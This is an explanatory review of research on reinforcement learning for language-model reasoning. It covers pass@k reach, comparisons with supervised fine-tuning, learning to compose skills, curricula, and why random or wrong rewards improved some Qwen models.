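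Suppose a model gets a problem right 2% of the time, the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1. The probability of a right answer is then multiplied by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026, which gives right answers a weight of 0.02 × 22,026 = 440.5. Wrong answers keep a weight of 0.98, so the new probability of a right answer is 440.5/441.5, or 0.998. A right answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the reward.

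Real models never reach that second case, because they turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Wu and colleagues point out that softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible solution therefore has some probability, which the formula could in principle raise. With β = 0.1, it would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2%.

Training can't follow the formula that far, because it has to find a solution before it can reinforce it. Eight rollouts include at least one success in 15% of groups if the success rate is 2%, and in fewer than one group in 100,000 if it is one in a million. The limit on what RL can learn in practice is therefore one of sampling. (Tests can add a stricter limit. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, which can put a very rare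 solution entirely out of reach.)

### Why reach can shrink

Wu and colleagues prove that the formula can never lower pass@k, because it raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor. In the earlier example, it would have raised the chance of solving problem B from 2% to 99.8%, but RL lowered it to zero. The observed losses must come from differences between real training and the formula.

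*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons. A problem with no correct rollout provides nothing to reinforce, and rare solutions can disappear as training concentrates probability on others. Both would affect problem B, where 85% of groups contain no success. Each success on problem A also changes parameters that the model uses for B. If A needs a common method and B needs a rare one, the model will try the common method more often on both. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

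This account also fits the way lost problems accumulated during training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On OlympiadBench, the number of lost problems rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end, while the number of gained problems fell from 13 to 5. Developers have tried to overcome the lack of correct rollouts by training for longer, ordering problems from easy to hard, and training on combinations of simpler skills.

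### The contrast with learning from a stronger model

SFT can train a model on solutions that the model did not find itself. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL-trained copy and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The latter was distilled, meaning it was trained by SFT on solutions from a stronger model, in this case the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved substantially more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

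That comparison used existing models with different training data. Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, for both methods. The table gives pass@256 in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME25 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
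| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

With a single attempt, RL matched or beat SFT on all five benchmarks with reported scores, for example by 85.0% to 78.2% on MATH500. With 256 attempts, SFT led on five of six benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of accuracy against number of attempts, because the two ends can favour different methods. Here, someone who looked at only one end would choose the wrong method for some purposes.

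Training on text that the model would rarely write causes much of the damage from SFT, but it also gives SFT its wider reach, because it can introduce a method that sampling would never have found. However, DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with RL, so the distilled model still depended on RL for its examples, as did many of the SFT models in earlier experiments.

### What reweighting means for generalisation

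RL can generalise even if it only reweights what the base model already does. On MATH500, which was not part of the training data in Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@1 more than doubled in 150 steps while pass@256 barely moved. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts, and training made it much better at solving them on the first attempt. Some of that gain probably comes from better answer formatting, because the prompts had no worked examples and base models often format answers badly without them.

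Whether the benefit carries over to other subjects depends on which behaviour RL makes more likely. Suppose a model checks its work on 10% of problems, and solves 60% of problems when it checks and 20% when it doesn't. If RL on mathematics makes it check 90% of the time, its accuracy rises from 24% to 56% without any new method. If the habit spreads to chemistry, where checking also helps, accuracy rises there too, even though the model has learned no chemistry. SFT seems to have produced the same effect in Ren and colleagues' experiment with Countdown, where training on a number game improved the model's answers to science questions.

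The formula does not explain why training on one subject would affect others, so that spread is an additional assumption. Transfer, like forgetting, has to come from the parameters that prompts share, and these can also spread a habit to problems where it does harm. RL may also reinforce something other than a way of reasoning, and some models improve even when the rewards are random.

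## Training on tasks the base model cannot solve

Yue and colleagues tested models mostly on mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers. The base models could solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so RL had little to add. Other researchers have therefore built tasks that a model rarely or never solves before training. On several of these tasks, RL extended what the model could solve, but only if the model earned some reward from the start or received other help until it did.

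### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 invented functions that transform strings of characters, then tested whether RL could teach it to combine them. The functions have meaningless names, so the model can't guess what they do. For example, `func_16` shortens any run of the same character to a single one, and `func_15` puts « before each character and » after it. The problem `func_15(func_16("aab"))` takes two steps:

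- `func_16("aab")` = "ab"
- `func_15("ab")` = "«a»«b»"

A model that ignored the inner function, or applied the two in the wrong order, would answer "«a»«a»«b»".

Yuan and colleagues first trained the model on single functions. The model solved problems with the definitions in the prompt, and they ran SFT on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant. All later prompts included only the names. They then trained three copies of the model. One had GRPO on single functions and another had GRPO on pairs, both with a reward for the correct output string. The third had repeated rounds of SFT on its own correct answers to problems with pairs. The tests combined functions left out of this later training, so no copy had practised combining them.

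| Later training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| SFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to about 15%. Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the errors on three-function problems. In the other copies, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by working out only one function. RL on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining mistakes came from working out a single function incorrectly.

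The habit carried over to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. A copy of Llama that had learned basic Countdown through SFT solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on string problems, including pairs, it solved 35% without any RL on Countdown. RL on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. A copy given the same RL on strings but no SFT on Countdown failed completely. Llama could presumably do simple arithmetic already, so the SFT may have taught it the answer format as well as the skill.

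### New skills and more reliable steps

Before RL, the model already had some ability to combine functions. It could solve most two-function problems given enough attempts, and its accuracy on three-function problems was about 5% in the paper's results, though the introduction describes it as near zero. Yuan and colleagues rely more on how pass@k changes with difficulty. With one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the RL model as the number of attempts grew. With five, the RL model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024, which they take as clear evidence of a new skill.

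A widening lead can also come from carrying out familiar steps more reliably. For example, a model might get each step of a chain right 20% of the time before RL and 70% after, on a task that requires every step to be right.

| Steps in the chain | One attempt, before / after | 1,000 attempts, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% / 49% | 100% / 100% |
| 6 | 0.006% / 12% | 6% / 100% |

In this example, the lead vanishes on short chains and grows on long ones, even though RL has only made the model do more often what it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reweighting alone cannot explain results like Yuan and colleagues', because a model may have all the parts of a solution without ever producing the whole. But reweighting the parts could produce whole solutions that the model almost never produced before, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as new.

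### Learning to combine skills by imitation

Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL is a key ingredient in learning to combine skills, because SFT on the same problems failed. But their SFT model could learn only from its own correct answers, not directly from its mistakes, whereas RL made answers that ignored the inner function less likely. Negative examples made little difference in the forgetting experiments, but they may matter more when one error accounts for most failures.

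SFT on better examples can teach composition. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses similar string problems with four functions. Accuracy was about 40% after SFT on composed examples, and RL then raised it to about 50%. RL without that SFT stayed below 3%, even with twice the token budget. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) used SFT to train two small models on texts in which GPT-4 had combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four and five skills, including skills left out of the training texts.

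### When separate skills fail to combine

RL doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. RL on problems with three to five parts helped substantially if the earlier SFT had included two-part examples. Without those examples, RL didn't help, even though the model could do the individual parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

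The starting success rate may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model already solved occasionally. *Select and Improve* used RL only on longer problems, where a model that had never practised combining parts would presumably earn almost no reward. The failure of direct RL on four-function strings fits this explanation.

Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but nearly always failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

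*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary problems by chaining two together, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 73.7% on chains of three, compared with 46.4% for a copy trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

How much RL seems to add to its starting model also depends on what the earlier SFT taught. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used the same RL data after two kinds of SFT. After SFT on the separate skills, the model with RL kept its lead over the model without RL at large numbers of attempts, but after SFT on the combined task, the model without RL had caught up by 32 attempts.

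In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied which combinations a model learns in Countdown. RL improved performance on problems with more numbers than in training and on expressions with new structures. But the model remained weak on expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 20 − (6 ÷ (1 + 2)). One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to write the 20 before it has worked out what to subtract.

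### Partial credit when every attempt fails

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles it had never solved. The puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for describing the factories, so the model can't have seen it in pretraining. In the main experiment, the model has to write a program that accepts tapes containing a given sequence of colours.

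Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress because no program earned a reward.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases a program passed. This gave it something to learn from, but after about 100 steps progress stalled, with almost no programs passing every test. They switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For roughly another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did so, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%, which they call "grokking". The trained model also solved the test puzzles.

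Training used 768 rollouts per step, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce one success about every 13 steps. The warm-up may have worked by making successes just common enough for RL to reinforce. Because the model received no worked solutions, this is stronger evidence than the string experiments that RL can find a method the starting model did not show. However, the model was told more than whether its answers were right or wrong, and many subjects have no equivalent of test cases. A half-finished mathematical proof, for example, is harder to grade automatically.

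In a separate set of tasks, models had to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After practising with rotating containers and rotating objects separately, the models improved on problems where both rotated at once, a better result than *OMEGA* had found in mathematics. They did much worse on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path.

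Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a model that Liu and colleagues trained with prolonged RL, as earlier evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The gains they cite were on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the starting model did poorly. Wu and colleagues also found gains on some tasks, but overall, the problems a later version of ProRL could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. Longer training seems to widen a model's range on some tasks and narrow it on others.

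### Models with known pretraining data

Researchers who use existing models can't be sure what those models learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training their own 100-million-parameter models on computer-generated arithmetic story problems. They could control the number of operations in each problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

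In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty.

On the familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. This matches what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence, where problems are difficult but the model still solves some of them. They conclude that RL extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are near this edge.

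More reliable steps may not be enough to explain these gains. If a model solved ten-operation problems half the time, and mistakes were equally likely at every step, it would solve a quarter of twenty-operation problems on one attempt and nearly all of them within 128 attempts. The base model's near-zero score therefore suggests that it failed on longer problems for some reason other than accumulated mistakes, unless its single-attempt accuracy on ten-operation problems was only a few per cent.

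Another experiment tested transfer to an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in the other. RL then used both settings equally. When the rarer setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model the harder problems in that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even with 20 operations. With 10 billion tokens of pretraining, even 1% is about 100 million tokens.

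Zhang and colleagues also compared RL with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more selective data. In their study, mid-training meant imitating worked solutions with the same loss as SFT. Both methods used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the researchers varied how they split a fixed amount of compute between them. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length. Using most of it for RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where combining the two methods beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

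This is unusually direct evidence that RL can generalise further than imitation, because both used the same problem range and computing budget. But it comes from very small models and one kind of arithmetic, and the best results on the longer problems still relied on some imitation beforehand. The design of the reward also affected the result, since rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on these problems by 4 to 5 points.

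### Starting from easier problems

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, but it can learn when even one succeeds. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers rises from 0.8% to 34%. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones this much if the model learns something it can use on both.

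*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* trains a model in three rounds. Each round first measures how many attempts, up to 256, the model needs to solve each training problem. SFT then trains the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what it can solve. Finally, GRPO trains it on a range of problems chosen to include some that it solves only occasionally. As the model improves, it starts to solve problems that it had always failed, and the next round can use them.

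The study tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on 538 problems in total. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but failed on 38 others that the starting models had solved.

These gains are hard to attribute to the order of the problems. The teacher's solutions could have introduced new methods, and the study did not test SFT on those solutions without RL. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, scored only 15.2% on MATH500. Many of its answers may have been cut off at the length limit or written in a format that the checker could not read, in which case training could have raised the score without making the model better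 at mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH500 after the curriculum, one of the paper's tables gives 63.9%, while another gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2.

A model can also prepare for RL without a stronger teacher. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems using several of the mathematician George Pólya's strategies, such as working backwards. They used the correct solutions that followed the strategies for SFT before GRPO. This raised pass@64 by 2.3 to 6.6 points on six benchmarks compared with GRPO alone.

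By itself, SFT on one to four of these solutions per problem raised average pass@64 only slightly, from 46.3% to about 47%. Its main benefit seems to have been giving RL more approaches to reinforce. The model still had outside help, because the prompts included descriptions and examples of each strategy.

### Evidence from large systems

Models trained with large amounts of RL solved open mathematical problems in 2026, as Epoch AI reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* and OpenAI in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An open problem has no known solution for a model to recall, so these results are good evidence that the systems can do more than repeat their training data. They are much weaker evidence of RL's contribution, because pretraining, SFT, tools and the number of attempts may all have helped. To isolate that contribution, a developer would have to give the base model the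 same problems, tools and number of attempts, and check its proofs just as carefully.

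## Training with random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models improve under RL with verifiable rewards because the reward teaches them which answers are right. They replaced the correct reward with others, including one decided by coin tosses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, gained 29.1 points on the benchmark MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with coin tosses. Models from other developers mostly gained nothing from coin tosses. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, but none accounts for all the results.

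### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. They changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 rather than 0:

- True: the answer is correct.
- Majority vote: the answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training.
- Format: the answer puts something in a box, as the model's standard prompt asks, whether or not it is correct.
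- Random: every answer has a 50% chance of a reward.
- Wrong: the answer matches a particular wrong answer. The researchers took the majority-vote answers and kept only the problems where the vote was wrong.

The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the results after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5 |
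| Wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2 |

True rewards had a larger advantage on harder and newer problems. On AIME24, they added 15.3 points, while random, wrong and format rewards each added about 10. On AIME25, which is newer than the model's training data, true rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The wrong reward doesn't reverse the true reward, because a correct solution earns 0, the same as most incorrect ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the rewarded wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the solutions that reach them contain mostly sound reasoning. The wrong reward may also act partly as a format reward, since an answer can earn it only if the checker can read it.

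The random reward worked at other probabilities too. When each answer had a 0.1% chance of a reward, only about one of the 64 problems in each training step had a rewarded answer among its 16 rollouts, and GRPO makes no update on the rest. The model still gained 15 to 20 points eventually, as it did when the chance was 30% or 70%. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight other models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are not specialised in mathematics, improved clearly with true, majority-vote, format and wrong rewards. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by at least 16 points. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true rewards. Random and wrong rewards did little for the Llama models or made them worse. Two published methods, training on a single example and training on the model's own majority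 vote, also worked on Qwen models but often failed on other models.

### Reasoning written as code

Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run it. It wrote a program and then predicted the output. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and then correctly answered 3√13.

The model's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Format rewards and wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%.

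Random rewards made the model use code more often, and most of the gain came from problems on which it switched from words to code. After 150 steps, the model solved 78 more of the 500 test problems than before training. On the 142 problems where it switched, its right answers rose from 34 to 98. Random rewards did not make the model better at using code. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, its right answers fell from 164 to 155.

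To test whether code caused the gains, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped the other models little.

Shao and colleagues also combined the other rewards with a ban on Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder benchmarks. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. They mention avoiding repetition as another habit that RL can easily strengthen.

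The same ban on Python helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, which was bad at using code. The model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. Rewards for format and for wrong answers each made the model worse on their own, but improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when combined with the ban. Spurious rewards can evidently help a model outside the Qwen family if they push it towards a method that works better for it.

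### Why random rewards should have no effect

The policy gradient is the average of the reward times ∇log p(y | x), the direction that makes the sampled answer y more likely. If the reward r is independent of the answer, this average splits into two factors:

E[r ∇log p(y | x)] = E[r] × E[∇log p(y | x)]

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1:

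E[∇log p(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the model answers 42 four times as often as 41 and coin tosses decide the rewards, 42 will get four times as many above-average rewards, but also four times as many below-average ones. Each answer's average advantage is therefore zero, even if most of the model's answers are right. So random rewards don't help simply because most of the rewarded answers are right.

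This result holds on average over many possible runs. A single run has a limited number of random rewards, so its updates may not cancel out, and the model can drift in either direction. Explaining the gains requires showing either that some part of the algorithm biases the updates, or that undirected drift can improve a model a great deal.

### How clipping could tilt the updates

Shao and colleagues proposed that the tilt comes from clipping. With a clipping limit of 20%, training on a rewarded answer stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value when the model sampled the batch, and training on an unrewarded answer stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

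| Probability when sampled | Upward pushes stop at | Downward pushes stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Between the two limits, upward and downward pushes balance on average. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, so clipping tends to bring the token's probability back down. A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is above 1. A token with probability 0.02 stops receiving upward pushes above 0.024, though it can end up higher if one update overshoots or if updates to other tokens raise it. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping lets common behaviour become more common while preventing rare behaviour from doing the same. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, common behaviour includes writing code.

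The upper limits alone don't establish this, because clipping also limits how far the probabilities of rare tokens can fall. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. The limits for the rarer token are 0.12 and 0.18, which correspond to 0.88 and 0.82 for the common one, so clipping restricts moves towards the common token as much as moves away from it. There may be a small tilt towards the common token over many batches, since a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves the rarer token's probability 4% lower than it started.

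The experiments support the clipping explanation more strongly than the arithmetic does. When the model was trained on random rewards with clipping, the average probability of the tokens in its own answers rose, and its score improved by about 21 points. Without clipping, that probability stayed about constant, and the score did not reliably improve over 650 steps.

Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in two ways. When they removed it from the loss, results varied greatly between runs, but some runs still reached high accuracy. So clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more reliable. When they instead changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update, clipping never applied and accuracy stayed roughly steady. But these runs made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have been too short to show a gain.

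In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 version, they present clipping as the explanation and add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the Qwen models' pretraining data included the test problems, which is called contamination, and that spurious rewards therefore only helped the models recall the answers. (This is a different group from those behind dynamic fine-tuning and *The Invisible Leash?*.)

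To check for memorisation, researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
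| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks for how many n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama invented a different question. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen was right 2% of the time and Llama 1%.

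These results are hard to explain without contamination of MATH-500. But they don't establish that contamination causes the gains from random rewards, since a model could have memorised the problems and still have improved because of other useful habits, such as writing code. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which the model can't have seen. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with correct rewards steadily improved it. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly made the model worse.

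Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious gains disappear when the model has nothing to recall. But the new problems also differ from those in MATH-500 because they require long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Habits that help on MATH-500 may not help with these calculations, so random rewards could have failed because there was no helpful habit to strengthen. A closer test would use new problems similar to those in MATH-500.

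They also compared the model's answers before and after RL. The wording changed less on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic problems, and the KL divergence per token was lower. This fits with recall, but also with the model already having a settled way of answering familiar kinds of problem.

### Memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers, using the versions that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards.

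Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. During training with wrong rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues take the MATH-500 result as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer. However, the correct answers would also become more predictable to a model that had learned a better method for MATH-500, and GRPO doesn't train a model to predict the problems, so the full text could become less predictable in either case.

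Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying from the MLP blocks, which hold much of a transformer's factual knowledge, recovered more than copying from the attention blocks. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, it was very low at every layer. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to it.

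The evidence for this location is indirect, because the earlier layers recovered accuracy too. Yan and colleagues also assumed part of their conclusion when they chose the questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model that had switched from reasoning in words to reasoning in code would show the same change.

Yan and colleagues also strengthened or weakened selected neurons in these layers. They report that this raised or lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks and left general reasoning intact. This is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the gains, but they could support either a useful method or the recall of memorised answers.

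Contamination does not easily explain the gains on Minerva, one of the benchmarks Yan and colleagues used to study it. Minerva was among the benchmarks with the largest gains from spurious rewards, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of only 0.4% of its problems. Unless the model had memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, much of the gain must have another cause. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

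### Certainty and model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) questions both the clipping explanation and the idea that only contaminated models benefit. The group, which is not the one behind *Retaining by Doing*, reports gains from spurious rewards in Llama models and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, as well as in Qwen-Math. If these gains are robust, contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't be the whole explanation.

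Chen and colleagues agree that clipping changes the model, but describe the change in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy is 0.61 for two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.33 for two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Under an earlier approximation, random rewards leave entropy unchanged on average. Chen and colleagues show that the approximation leaves out clipping, and that clipping lowers entropy, making the model more certain.

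In Chen and colleagues' experiments, more certainty did not reliably improve accuracy. This makes sense because a more certain model repeats its usual approach more often, whether or not it works. They therefore reject clipping as the cause of the gains. They also prove an upper bound on the average size of clipping's correction to the objective, and this bound shrinks as the training steps get smaller. But a small correction could still matter, because under random rewards the rest of the gradient averages to zero.

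Their explanation is that the gains depend on how often the model is already right. A random reward does damage when it reinforces a wrong answer. If 12 of 16 rollouts are right, coin tosses reward about two wrong answers, compared with about six if only 4 are right. Stronger models should therefore suffer less damage and be more likely to improve. This helps explain why weak models do badly, but it is less clear why strong models should improve, since coin tosses penalise right answers as often as they reward them.

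### Identical rollouts with different results

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rollouts and rewards are enough to explain the gains. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one came after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

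Each of the two checkpoints generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic story problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same rewards for both. The table gives accuracy in per cent over 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Rollouts from | Model trained | Start | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
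| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The score of 80.0% is unrepresentative. That run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain across all sixteen runs was 4.5, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. The results with the later checkpoint's rollouts are more convincing. Even without its best run, the later model gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 2 for the earlier one.

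This is a serious problem for the explanation based on model strength, at least if strength matters only through the rollouts. Both models received the same number of wrong answers that were accidentally rewarded, so something else about the later checkpoint must have made it respond more. The rollouts also mattered, because both models gained more on average from the later checkpoint's answers, as Chen and colleagues would expect.

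The experiment is also evidence against contamination as the full explanation. Some runs improved greatly even though the problems were synthetic, so the model could not have memorised their answers. Contamination may still account for part of Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

Mao and colleagues think the results also count against the clipping explanation, but the case for this is weaker. Shao and colleagues say that clipping strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and that the effect on accuracy depends on whether those tendencies are useful. Two checkpoints with different tendencies could then respond differently to the same rollouts. The experiment does rule out an account in which the algorithm and the data determine the result regardless of the model.

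### Training on meaningless questions

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. The model, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from later in mid-training, started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems. After training with random rewards, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the researchers also removed the instruction, so that the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

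A model could not learn arithmetic from these questions. The instruction presumably led the model to respond as it would to a real problem, and some runs happened to reinforce useful features of those responses. One such feature may be the format. If many of the original answers lacked the marked line, a model that learned to include it would score much higher without getting better at arithmetic.

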